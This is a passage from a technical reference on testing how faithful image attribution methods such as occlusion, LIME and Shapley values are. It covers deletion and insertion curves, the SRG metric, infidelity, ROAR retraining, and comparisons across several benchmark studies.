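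*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) plots deletion on a logarithmic horizontal axis because the evidence in a very large image can cover less than 0.01% of its pixels. On a linear axis, a ranking that places this evidence in the first 0.01% of pixels would have almost the same area under the curve as one that places it in the first 0.1%.

### When deletion and insertion disagree

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion tends to give better results to maps that mark a few small areas sharply, and insertion to maps that spread the scores out. It prefers deletion because the first altered images stay close to the original. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion favoured broader maps, for models that outline objects, and advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

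*AgroVisNet* (2026) got opposite results from deletion and insertion on a CNN that identifies diseases from photos of leaves. Over 200 images, two versions of Grad-CAM had deletion areas of 0.356 and 0.340, while a random ranking had 0.225 (lower is better). Insertion favoured the Grad-CAM maps. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing one compact area leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. It concludes that insertion is more informative for such images.

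That may be right, but missingness bias could produce the same result. If the random ranking removed scattered pixels, it would have covered the leaf with artificial edges much sooner than a ranking that removed one compact area. Deciding which test is more informative after seeing which one the method passed is also risky.

### Seventeen rankings, or seven

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the result of a faithfulness test depends on how the test hides segments. They ranked the same explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photos in 40 set-ups, which combined five baselines, four segment counts from 25 to 5,000 and two ResNet-50s. They compared several gradient-based methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers, and a random ranking. The comparison included none of the four black-box methods.

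Hiding the most influential segments first gave 17 different rankings, and hiding the least influential first gave 23. When hidden segments were filled with pixels from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods if the most influential segments were hidden first, and last if the least influential were. Filling with a diffusion model instead reversed these two results. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could in principle promote any method by picking the set-up that suits it.

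SRG gave only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the list. To see why, let R be the average area for a random ranking. This is the survival score from the section on baselines, and it depends on the fill, the segments and the classifier. Then

SRG = (R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

Each bracket is the improvement over chance in one test, and R cancels out of the sum. R also limits how large each improvement can be. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so deletion can beat chance by at most R and insertion by at most 1 − R. If a harsh fill destroys the prediction quickly and R is 0.1, all reasonable rankings have deletion areas within 0.1 of each other, and their order depends on small accidental differences. Insertion can then beat chance by up to 0.9. With a gentle fill, R is high, so deletion can improve more and insertion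 less. The two limits always add up to 1, so SRG has the same maximum with any fill.

The measurements fit this account. The spread between methods correlated with R at 0.88 for deletion and −0.92 for the opposite order. Across the 40 set-ups, the variance of LRP's improvement over chance was 0.011 in one test and 0.013 in the other, while the variance of its SRG was 0.0005.

A measure can give consistent results and still be wrong, though. With the fills that preserved least of the prediction, a random ranking beat established methods in both tests. Any method that loses to a random ranking in both tests also has a negative SRG, so combining the tests doesn't remove the damage from a bad fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines, so no single fill determines the outcome. However, all three are plain fills and may share a bias.

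### Do the scores match the size of the drop?

Deletion, insertion and SRG depend only on how the scores rank the segments. LIME with equal weights also ranks the dogs first, so it gets the same results as the Shapley values even though its scores differ. Other tests check the sizes of the scores by hiding a set H of segments and comparing the sum of their scores with the resulting fall in the output, v(N) − v(N \ H).

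Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is the average squared gap between the two. For hidden segments, it is

infidelity = average over H of [ β · Σ_{i in H} score_i − (v(N) − v(N \ H)) ]²

The factor β rescales a method's scores to best fit the drops, so that methods with different units can be compared. The general definition also covers other changes to the image, such as added noise. Here is the infidelity for the dog image, with all 16 masks weighted equally, where lower is better.

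| Scores | Without rescaling (β = 1) | With the best β |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| Shapley values | 0.133 | 0.048 |

Shapley values have the highest infidelity without rescaling but tie for the lowest with it. They correctly predict the drop when all three dogs are hidden, but they also predict a drop of 0.267 for one hidden dog and 0.533 for two, when there is no actual drop. Rescaling shrinks those errors, so a reported infidelity means little unless readers know whether the scores were rescaled.

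Sensitivity-n fixes the number n of hidden features. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as a strict property, in which the scores of any n features must add up to the change caused by removing them. It proves that the methods it compares can satisfy this for every n only if the model behaves linearly. In practice, researchers hide many random sets of n features and report the correlation between the summed scores and the drops. On the dog image, the result depends entirely on n:

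| Segments hidden (n) | Feature ablation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |

When n is 1 or 2, at least one dog stays visible, so only hiding the grass lowers the output. Feature ablation predicts this perfectly, while the Shapley values predict the reverse. When n is 3, hiding all the dogs lowers the output by 0.8, while hiding two dogs and the grass lowers it by 0.1, so the test now favours the Shapley values. A study that tests only small sets will tend to favour single-removal scores when the evidence is redundant.

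*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) reports that sensitivity-n is noisy on large photos if it removes single pixels, because 100 random sets of pixels are a tiny fraction of the possible sets. The paper's version removes whole segments instead, and gave much more stable results when repeated on the same photos.

### Testing removal with removal

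These tests and the four explanation methods all hide parts of the image, so a method might score well only because its procedure resembles the test.

Which method scores best on infidelity depends partly on how the test masks the image. The paper that introduced infidelity showed that many existing explanation methods each minimise it for a particular kind of change to the image. Feature ablation, for instance, has an infidelity of exactly zero if the test hides one segment at a time. LIME chooses its scores to minimise nearly the same squared error as infidelity, over random masks.

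The same applies to the curves. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that a brute-force search for the order with the best test result would itself be a kind of occlusion explanation. Newer methods come close to this. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly, then evaluates its rankings by the difference between them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve to examine what such a score leaves out. It notes that a high insertion area shows that the revealed pixels are sufficient along that one sequence of images, and it also checks the network's hidden computation.

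The problem also arises when a paper changes a method and a test together. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) introduces corrected versions of RISE and of the deletion test. On a ResNet-50, the corrected RISE improved on the original by 14% in the ordinary deletion test and by 25% in the corrected one. The 14% figure is more convincing because the paper didn't introduce the ordinary test.

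Blücher and colleagues compared several combinations of baselines for computing Shapley values and for testing them. Scores were generally highest when both used the same baseline, and a mismatch lowered the SRG by up to 0.07. They answer the objection by pointing out that Shapley values kept their lead even with the worst-matching baseline they tried, with an SRG of 0.40 against 0.35 for LRP.

This answers only part of the objection. The lead was less secure in a deletion test that used a diffusion model to fill the hidden regions, where Shapley values with a mean-colour baseline beat chance by 0.20 and LRP by 0.21. A mismatched baseline also changes only the fill. The explanation and the test still hid the same 25 segments, which may favour methods that score segments over those that score pixels.

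Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite problem in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Most scores describe a segment's effect relative to a particular baseline, so a test with another baseline can penalise an explanation for failing to predict an effect it wasn't meant to measure. Both arguments have some merit. A matched test checks whether the scores are right for their own baseline, while a mismatched test checks whether the ranking still holds when the baseline changes. A user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a watermark, whatever replaces it, needs the mismatched test.

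### Distribution shift and retraining

Most of the altered images in a deletion test look nothing like the training photos, a problem known as distribution shift, so missingness bias can distort the curve. Samek and colleagues describe a related failure in a test where integrated gradients caused by far the fastest initial fall in the output but then stalled. They suspect the method had found pixels whose removal fools the network, a problem they didn't see with occlusion.

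Stopping a deletion test early limits the shift, and Gevaert and colleagues hide at most 15% of the pixels in theirs. But stopping early can change which ranking scores best when the evidence is redundant. After one segment of the dog image is deleted, the output is 0.8 under the ablation ranking and 0.9 under the Shapley ranking. A test that stops there favors the ablation ranking, which puts the grass first.

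Retraining is a more thorough remedy. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which works like this:

1. Explain the network's prediction for every image in the dataset, including the training images.
2. Hide the highest-scoring part of each image, for example the top 90% of its pixels.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. A lower figure counts in favour of the explanation.

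The retrained network was trained on images with holes, so the holes should no longer disrupt its predictions. ROAR reported that many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Cai and colleagues reproduced this with three gradient-based methods on three small datasets. When the top 90% of pixels were removed, all three did worse than random removal.

They attribute this largely to negative scores. Part of an object can get a negative score because it is stronger evidence for a rival class. Hiding the highest-scoring pixels first leaves that part visible, and the new network learns to recognise the object from it. In their example, a photo of a kite, the remaining pixels still showed part of the kite. Accuracy stayed high even though the explanation correctly showed what the original network had used.

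Gevaert and colleagues reject ROAR for the more basic reason that a retrained network can use evidence the original network ignored. The test therefore measures what information the dataset contains rather than what the original network relied on. They add that the new network may also learn from the shape or position of the removed areas.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-scoring pixels instead of removing them, so an explanation does well if the retrained network is accurate. KAFT-C, the version that needs the least compute, retrains only the last layer, which keeps the test closer to the original network. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

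The evidence for these tests is weaker than it looks. The researchers assumed from theory that integrated gradients should beat the other two methods, and when it did, they counted that in the new tests' favour. But when integrated gradients did barely better than chance for one transformer on ImageNet, they blamed the method rather than the tests. The tests are hard to refute if they are considered right whether or not their results match the theory. The researchers do give specific reasons for the failure, and those reasons fit the finding that a smoothed version of integrated gradients did well on the same transformer.

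All retraining tests need the network's weights or its training procedure, so a user with black-box access can't run them. They also take a lot of computation with the four methods. Before any retraining, explaining 1.3 million ImageNet photos with 1,000 LIME masks each takes 1.3 billion model calls, or about 15 days at 1,000 images per second. Explaining a tenth of the photos would take a day and a half.

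### Do the tests agree with one another?

Gevaert and colleagues ran many tests on many explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, using 256 images from each of eight datasets. Most pairs of tests had low correlations, which suggests that they measure different properties, even though all but one are meant to measure accuracy. Pairs that differ only in whether the most or the least important features are removed first had strong negative correlations, so Gevaert and colleagues recommend running only one of each pair to save time. On ImageNet, versions of the same test with different fills agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.92.

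This result can be consistent with Blücher and colleagues' finding that both the order and the fill change the outcome, because the two studies calculated different things. Gevaert and colleagues took one explanation method at a time, checked whether images with high values in one test also had high values in another, and averaged the results over the methods. Blücher and colleagues compared the methods with each other. A photo whose class is hard to destroy will have a large deletion area with almost any fill, so the ranking of images can stay the same while the ranking of methods changes. For choosing an explanation method, the ranking of methods matters, so these correlations are not a good reason to drop one test from each pair.

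Single images are poor evidence as well. Gevaert and colleagues measured how consistently each test ranked the methods from one image to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance. Most tests had low values, and insertion's was among the lowest. Results also differed between datasets. In most tests, DeepSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, scored better than DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60–80% of ImageNet photos, but worse on most handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues advise running the tests on the images and classifier being studied and checking whether the differences are statistically significant.

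Three of the tests don't rely on hiding parts of the image. Max-Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so it tests robustness, not accuracy. Impact Coverage pastes in an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to change the network's prediction, and checks how far the highest-scoring pixels overlap with it. Because the patch changed the prediction, at least some of its pixels must have mattered, though perhaps not all of them were necessary. Parameter Randomization replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and recalculates the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. This test can identify a useless method but can't rank the good ones. Some methods also passed it on one dataset and failed it on another.

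### What faithfulness leaves out

Many studies also check whether a map marks the object that a person would point to. In the pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues ran alongside their own tests, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that annotators drew around the object. They explain that this doesn't measure faithfulness, because if a network labels a photo "car" based on the road, a map that correctly marks the road counts as a miss. The pointing game is still useful if the question is whether the network can locate objects, or if independent evidence shows that it uses them.

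A map's usefulness to people is separate from its faithfulness. Gevaert and colleagues note that user studies are difficult to set up, that their results are subjective and may not apply to other datasets, and that a map can make sense to people without being faithful to the model. The type of question also matters. In a user study for the 2021 paper that corrected RISE, participants rated maps from a corrected version of occlusion sensitivity much higher than the ordinary ones for trust, satisfaction and understanding. Such ratings measure what people like, but not whether the extra trust was justified.

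A stricter study would ask participants to predict what the classifier will do with an altered image and compare their answers with its output. An explanation could do well on the deletion and insertion tests and still help little with this. For example, the Shapley ranking does best on both tests for the dog image, but participants couldn't tell from its scores whether covering one dog would change the prediction.

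## Which method proved most faithful in comparative studies?

In two direct benchmark comparisons on ordinary photos, methods that average over many masks did better than single removal. The evidence comparing LIME with Shapley values is much less clear. The ranking of the methods also changes with the classifier, the kind of image and the number of model calls.

### Shapley values against single removal

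Blücher and colleagues compared explanation methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos, using 25 segments per photo. They filled hidden segments by classical inpainting and measured each method's SRG, which is the insertion area minus the deletion area. The SRG is 0 for a random ranking and at most 1.

| Method | Baseline used for the scores | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Classical inpainting | 0.47 |
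| Shapley values | Dataset mean | 0.40 |
| LRP | None | 0.35 |
| Single removal | Classical inpainting | 0.33 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient at each pixel) | None | 0.25 |
| Single inclusion | Classical inpainting | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 0.23 |

Feature ablation (single removal) did far better than chance, but Shapley values scored 0.14 higher with the same inpainting. The fill can't explain the whole difference, because Shapley values with their worst baseline, the dataset mean, still scored 0.07 higher than feature ablation with the fill that matched the test.

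Single removal needs 26 model calls for 25 segments. Shapley values need many more, so Blücher and colleagues used few segments to help the estimates converge. The table therefore compares single removal with nearly exact Shapley values, and a user who samples only a few segment orders may not see Shapley values lead by the same margin. LRP scored 0.35 with one backward pass, but it needs access to the network's layers.

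The choice of output may also matter. Blücher and colleagues computed the scores from the logarithm of the probability, while the test curves use the probability itself. Taking the logarithm can change a Shapley ranking but not a ranking from single removal, where every score compares one output with the same full-image output and the logarithm keeps outputs in order. On the log scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 2.3 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as 0.59, so changes to nearly blank images have much more influence on Shapley values. Shapley values for plain probabilities might therefore do better or worse than the table suggests.

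This lead almost disappeared in Blücher and colleagues' deletion test with a diffusion fill. Shapley values beat chance by 0.20 or 0.22, depending on their baseline, compared with 0.19 for single inclusion and 0.18 for single removal. Deletion starts from the full image, where single-removal scores are most accurate, which may partly explain the smaller gap. Single inclusion also moved ahead of single removal, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to rank them.

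### The same masks with different formulas

A benchmark that compares complete methods can't show whether the best one did well because of its masks, its segments or its formula. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, criticize earlier comparisons for this, including one by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues on datasets with known explanations. They split the methods into parts and tested over 300 combinations of them on 1,000 ImageNet photos, one per class, using ResNet-50 and two older CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-16.

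They divided each photo into about 49 segments, using either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC, and scored the segments with several formulas:

- Prediction difference is the full image's output minus the average output over the masks that hide the segment.
- RISE's formula is the average output over the masks that show the segment.
- LIME's formula is a linear model fitted by least squares, here with equal weights and no regularisation.
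- SHAP's formula is a similar fit with Kernel SHAP's weights.

The table gives the SRG in per cent, so 13.3 corresponds to 0.133 on Blücher and colleagues' scale. Each figure is an average over the three networks, the segment types and the map types.

| Masks | Model calls | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment hidden | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One segment showing | 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
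| Random, half hidden on average | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random, half hidden on average | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random, half hidden on average | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Very few hidden or very few showing | 400 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Very few hidden or very few showing | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

When one segment is hidden at a time, every formula gives the same ranking and therefore the same score. With 400 or more random masks, their scores differ by less than 2 points. Changing the masks has a much larger effect. LIME's formula scores 13.3 when segments are hidden one at a time and 25.8 with thousands of random masks.

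Fifty random masks are too few for a reliable regression on 49 segments. The linear model has 50 coefficients, counting the constant, so it can fit the 50 outputs exactly, including every effect that isn't additive, and it spreads those effects over the scores. Prediction difference uses simple averages, which don't require solving for all the segments at once, and it still scored 16.0. The regularisation in LIME's own software would probably make the problem less severe. LIME users who can run only about one mask per segment should still expect a poor ranking, possibly worse than feature ablation would give with the same number of masks.

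**Why the formulas agree.** Part of the agreement follows from algebra. For segment i, let a_i be the average output over all masks that show it and h_i the average over all masks that hide it. Half of all masks show the segment, so a_i and h_i always average to m, the mean output over all masks, which is the same for every segment. Then

RISE = a_i

prediction difference = v(N) − h_i = a_i + v(N) − 2m

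LIME = a_i − h_i = 2a_i − 2m

The scores from RISE, prediction difference and LIME all increase with a_i, so with enough random masks the three methods rank the segments identically. For the dog image, RISE's formula gives each dog 0.85 and the grass 0.80, prediction difference gives 0.25 and 0.20, and LIME gives 0.20 and 0.10.

Only the SHAP column tests a formula with a different goal, and that column is also in some doubt. Ordinary weighted regression multiplies every term in each equation, including the constant, by the square root of the weight. Pihlgren and Främling's printed formula uses the full weight and leaves the constant unchanged. If their software does the same, its scores might not approach the Shapley values, however many masks they use. Their result is good evidence that simple averages and LIME are nearly interchangeable on random masks, but weaker evidence about how LIME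 compares with Shapley values.

### Do the masks explain the gap?

In both benchmarks, removing one region at a time was less faithful than averaging over many masks. Results from the second suggest that this difference is due more to the masks than to the formula used to compute the scores, but the methods also differed in the number of model calls.

At 50 calls, random masks beat single removal by only 2.7 points, and only with simple averages. The other 9.6 points of the gap between 13.3 and 25.6 appeared as the number of random masks grew. Single removal can't use more calls, because an image with 49 segments has only 49 single-segment masks. Feature ablation is therefore only slightly less faithful than random masking at 50 calls, but much less faithful at 400.

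Extra calls don't help with every set of masks, though. The last two rows of the table use masks that hide very few segments or show very few, in roughly the order that Kernel SHAP uses by default. Apart from the blank and full images, even 8,000 such masks each hide or show only one to three of the 49 segments. They scored 14.7 to 18.8, while 400 random masks scored 22.3 to 24.1 with at most a tenth as many calls. This is the best evidence that the choice of masks matters, apart from the number of calls.

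Uneven sampling of segment pairs can explain the low score of 9.0 for prediction difference. The budget of 400 covers the blank image, the full image, the 98 masks that hide or show one segment, and only 300 of the 1,176 possible hidden pairs. An image with only two hidden segments still gets a high output, so if some segments appear in more of these pairs than others, their average output when hidden rises and their scores fall, regardless of their importance.

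The test may favour random masks. Pihlgren and Främling computed the SRG from ten images per curve, with 0% to 100% of the pixels hidden in equal steps, so eight of the ten have between 11% and 89% hidden. Random masks hide about half the image, close to the middle of this range, whereas masks that hide or show at most three of 49 segments fall outside it. This is a version of the circularity objection from the previous section. A test limited to nearly complete images might produce a different ranking.

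Pihlgren and Främling also softened the edges of their masks, which weakens the removal of a single segment. Each hidden segment fades from the mean colour at its centre towards the original pixels at its edge. From their settings, we estimate that a single hidden square in a 224 × 224 image keeps about 21% of its contrast with the mean colour at the centre and about 75% at the corners. Over the whole square, the mask removes only about 56% of the contrast. When a random mask hides neighbouring squares together, their fades overlap and much more of the content disappears.

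When Blücher and colleagues replaced whole segments without soft edges, single removal reached 70% of the Shapley score, compared with about half of the best score in the other benchmark. That benchmark's soft edges may explain some of the difference. Its smaller segments may too, since cutting an object into more pieces makes it more likely that the rest of the object compensates for a hidden piece. But even with sharp edges and large segments, single removal scored lower than Shapley values, so these details can't explain the whole gap.

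The benchmarks disagree about which one-at-a-time method is better, single removal or single inclusion. Blücher and colleagues gave single removal 0.33 and single inclusion 0.25, while Pihlgren and Främling gave them 13.3% and 14.9%. The baseline is a plausible cause. Blücher and colleagues used classical inpainting, which has to extend a single visible segment over the other 24 and could smear its colours across the picture, whereas Pihlgren and Främling surrounded the visible segment with a constant colour. When Blücher and colleagues computed single inclusion with pixels from training photos instead, it scored slightly above single removal, although they had also changed the test.

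*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* reports an experiment in which the formula did matter, which limits how far the result about formulas extends. On normal-sized photos, the paper's method, WaFR, divides the image into 256 squares, draws 1,023 random masks and fits a sparse regression, which sets many coefficients to zero. It also adds a small correction based on the difference between average outputs. Removing the regression and keeping only the averages made the deletion area worse, raising it by 0.048 on both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, but slightly improved the insertion area, by 0.008 and 0.032 respectively.

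Across both tests combined, the regression gained 0.040 on the ResNet-50 and 0.016 on the VGG-16. These gains are modest and may be partly due to the regression using logits while the averages use probabilities. Still, a formula that assumes most squares don't matter can help when there are only four masks per square. The simple formulas that Pihlgren and Främling compared don't assume this.

### Segments and smooth maps

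SLIC beat the 7 × 7 grid with every formula. For LIME, the average SRG rose from 15.0 to 17.4 when each segment had one score. These averages are lower than 24 because they also include the poor sets of masks. The 2.4-point gain is larger than the difference between the formulas but far smaller than the effect of the masks. On scanned documents, a coarse grid beat SLIC on insertion, so SLIC's advantage may not hold outside ordinary photos.

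Pihlgren and Främling also tested smooth maps, in which each pixel gets a weighted average of the scores of nearby segments. Smoothing raised LIME's SRG from 15.0 to 16.8 on the grid and from 17.4 to 18.2 with SLIC. It also improved SRG for the other formulas, and it needs no extra model calls.

Some of this gain may come from how the test handles tied scores. Each step hides a ninth of the pixels, or about five and a half of the 49 squares. If all the pixels in a square have the same score, the test has to choose arbitrarily which pixels in the split square to hide first, whereas a smooth map ranks those pixels. Smoothing also favours pixels near other high-scoring segments, which makes sense for a large object but could blur the evidence from a small logo.

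### Comparisons with a random map

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* compares WaFR with 12 other black-box methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos, and includes two maps that ignore the classifier. One ranks the pixels at random, and the other always marks the centre. The table leaves out WaFR and several methods outside the scope of this reference. Partition SHAP is the Partition Explainer, which repeatedly cuts rectangles in half and is described in the section on segments. The last column for each network gives the rank correlation between the scores in random sets of patches and the change in output when those patches are hidden.

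| Map | ResNet-50: deletion | Insertion | Correlation | VGG-16: deletion | Insertion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | Near 0 | 0.090 | 0.239 | Near 0 |
| Centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.184 | 0.169 | 0.507 | 0.172 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 | 0.107 | 0.615 | 0.440 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 | 0.115 | 0.675 | 0.386 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.635 | 0.388 |
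| Kernel SHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 | 0.117 | 0.557 | 0.386 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 | 0.051 | 0.659 | 0.533 |

On VGG-16, occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP all did worse than the random map on the deletion metric. On ResNet-50, occlusion did worse than the random map and the other three did only slightly better, with a margin of error of up to 0.02 for each figure. The same methods beat the random map by about 0.3 or more on the insertion metric, so a researcher who ran only deletion might wrongly conclude that none of them works.

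As with the leaf photos in the previous section, the random map may do well on deletion because it hides scattered pixels instead of compact areas. A random ranking of whole segments would be a fairer comparison. On the ResNet-50, the random map scores 0.352 on insertion but 0.152 on deletion, which suggests that the two tests used different fills.

We can correct for this by subtracting the random map's difference from that of each method.

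| Method | Combined gain over random, ResNet-50 | Combined gain over random, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.468 | 0.459 |
| RISE | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| LIME | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.303 | 0.291 |
| Occlusion | 0.263 | 0.359 |
| Centre map | 0.182 | 0.189 |

LIME outperforms occlusion and Kernel SHAP on both networks, though its lead over occlusion on the VGG-16 is small. Always marking the centre of the image achieves about half of LIME's gain, because the object is usually in the middle of an ImageNet photo. Without this control, readers may mistake the effect of centred objects for faithfulness.

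Partition SHAP ranks first in this comparison, but Kernel SHAP doesn't show the large lead that Blücher and colleagues found for Shapley values. Both methods estimate Shapley-family scores, but they use different regions and masks. This fits the view that the masks matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because each method ran with its own published settings and the number of model calls differed.

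The order is different again in the correlation column. On the VGG-16, occlusion scored 0.440, while LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored under 0.39. However, LIME ranked the pixels better than occlusion in the other two tests combined.

WaFR's baseline replaces hidden squares with blocks of their own mean colour, which keeps a coarse impression of the content. In a regression on 1,023 masks, R² on new masks was about 0.07 higher with this baseline than with a constant grey, so the network's responses were closer to additive. Background patches were also less likely to appear falsely important. With grey, hiding a background patch changed the ResNet-50's logit more than hiding the median object patch in 22.4% of cases, compared with 16.2% with the block means. The paper also tested this baseline with occlusion, RISE and Kernel SHAP on larger images. The share of their positive scores that fell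 on the annotated target changed by at most 0.06, much less than the differences between methods.

### CNNs and vision transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photos. The black-box methods tested were occlusion, RISE and LIME. One of the two faithfulness tests, a form of sensitivity-n, hides 224 randomly chosen input features at a time, well under 1% of the image, and does this 20 times per photo.

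| Method on the ResNet-50 | Correlation test | Second faithfulness test | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.007 | 0.160 | 0.95 |
| RISE | −0.003 | 0.170 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.94 |
| Random | About 0 | Not given | 0.61 |

In the correlation test, the average correlations were close to zero for every method on every network, all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Results for single photos varied by 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance would produce, since correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers vary by about 0.23. Hiding so few scattered pixels probably doesn't change the output enough to measure. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

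The averages also scatter around zero by about 0.03, although chance would move each one by only about 0.007 if it came from 1,000 photos. The pointing-game scores suggest that some averages may have come from fewer photos. For three of the eight networks, all 11 scores are exact multiples of 0.02, as they would be if computed from 50 photos. The ResNet-50 isn't one of the three, but small differences anywhere in this benchmark deserve caution.

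The second faithfulness test hides 448 features at a time in order of their scores. LIME did worse than occlusion on seven of the eight networks, but the differences between the methods just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The test also puts LIME at a disadvantage because Nishankar and colleagues replaced every score with its absolute value. A segment that counts against the class then ranks alongside one that counts for it, and any negative score that LIME produces by sampling error is treated as a sign of importance.

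The pointing game tests localisation, not faithfulness. The boxes around the objects cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores 0.61 and a score near 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. On the transformer ViT-B/16, LIME scored 0.87 and occlusion 0.76, the reverse of their order on the CNN. Across all eight networks, the method rankings in this test had an average correlation of only 0.35. A ranking from one network is therefore weak evidence about another, and results from transformers are little help in choosing a method for a CNN.

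### Defects, tumours and planted targets

Photos filled mostly by one object contain a lot of redundant evidence. Industrial and medical images often contain little, because a scratch or a small tumour may be the only evidence for the class. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* includes two sets of photos of defective products, VisA and Real-IAD, and crops from microscope slides of lymph nodes, all classified by versions of a small ResNet. The figures are deletion areas on a logarithmic axis, where lower is better.

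| Map | VisA | Real-IAD | Lymph-node crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.899 |
| Occlusion | 0.851 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| RISE | 0.897 | 0.793 | 0.860 |
| LIME | 0.916 | 1.130 | 0.871 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.953 | 0.850 | 0.837 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.794 | 0.804 | 0.750 |

Occlusion did better than LIME on all three datasets, though only the difference on Real-IAD is clearly larger than the margin of error. LIME did much worse there than the random map. As the dog example suggests, removing one region at a time works well when nothing else in the image can replace the defect. LIME doesn't benefit from this lack of redundancy, and when a superpixel is much larger than the defect, the background dilutes its score.

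The result doesn't extend to whole slides, which are up to 110,000 pixels wide. There, Kernel SHAP scored a patch with tumour higher than a nearby patch without it 77.8% of the time, compared with 74.4% for LIME, 62.5% for occlusion and about 50% for chance. On the slide used for timing, occlusion made only 50 calls to the classifier, so each occluded patch covered a huge area. The figures measure agreement with a pathologist's outlines, which the classifier may not follow exactly.

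The paper also trained small CNNs to detect a checkerboard square hidden among squares with other patterns in generated scenes. A network that does this reliably has to use the checkerboard, so the correct location is known. The methods used similar numbers of model calls, about 175 for scenes 512 pixels wide and 195 for scenes 8,192 pixels wide. The table shows roughly how often each method's highest-scoring point fell on the checkerboard.

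| Method | 512 pixels | 8,192 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 98% | 25% |
| Occlusion | 47% | 1% |
| LIME | 35% | 49% |
| Kernel SHAP | 17% | Under 1% |

Kernel SHAP does worst here, which again shows that the theory behind a score doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a couple of hundred model calls. RISE and LIME both use random masks, so the large gap between them at 512 pixels must have another cause, such as LIME's segments or the noise in its regression.

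Occlusion can choose the right patch and still miss the checkerboard, so its 1% doesn't show that it chose the wrong one. With 195 calls, each patch on the large scenes is about 585 pixels wide, while the checkerboard is at most 256 pixels wide. All the pixels in a patch have the same score, and the test picks one of them at random. Even if occlusion found the right patch every time, it would hit the largest checkerboard in only about 19% of scenes. LIME's superpixels can follow the edges of the checkerboard, which may be why it did better on the large scenes.

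In another test with a known location, the paper joined four photos of different classes into one picture and measured the share of positive scores that fell in the photo of the explained class. Kernel SHAP scored 0.846, occlusion 0.655, LIME 0.627 and RISE 0.280, compared with 0.25 for chance. This order is almost the reverse of the one for the small checkerboard scenes, because this test adds up all the positive scores instead of checking only the highest point. RISE's scores are averages of outputs, so they are positive nearly everywhere, and even a map with the right ranking scores close to chance.

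WaFR, the paper's own method, did best or close to best in most of these tests. On large images, it first hides one region at a time, then subdivides only the regions that change the output when hidden. According to the paper, this search can miss redundant evidence, so it could fail on a photo with three dogs, as feature ablation does.

### Which methods each study tested

None of these four studies tests all four methods in their usual forms.

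| Study | Feature ablation | Occlusion sensitivity | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blücher and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Sampled |
| Pihlgren and Främling | Yes, with soft edges | Only without overlap | Yes, with equal weights | Kernel SHAP's formula |
| *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* | Not separately | Yes | Yes | Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP |
| Nishankar and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

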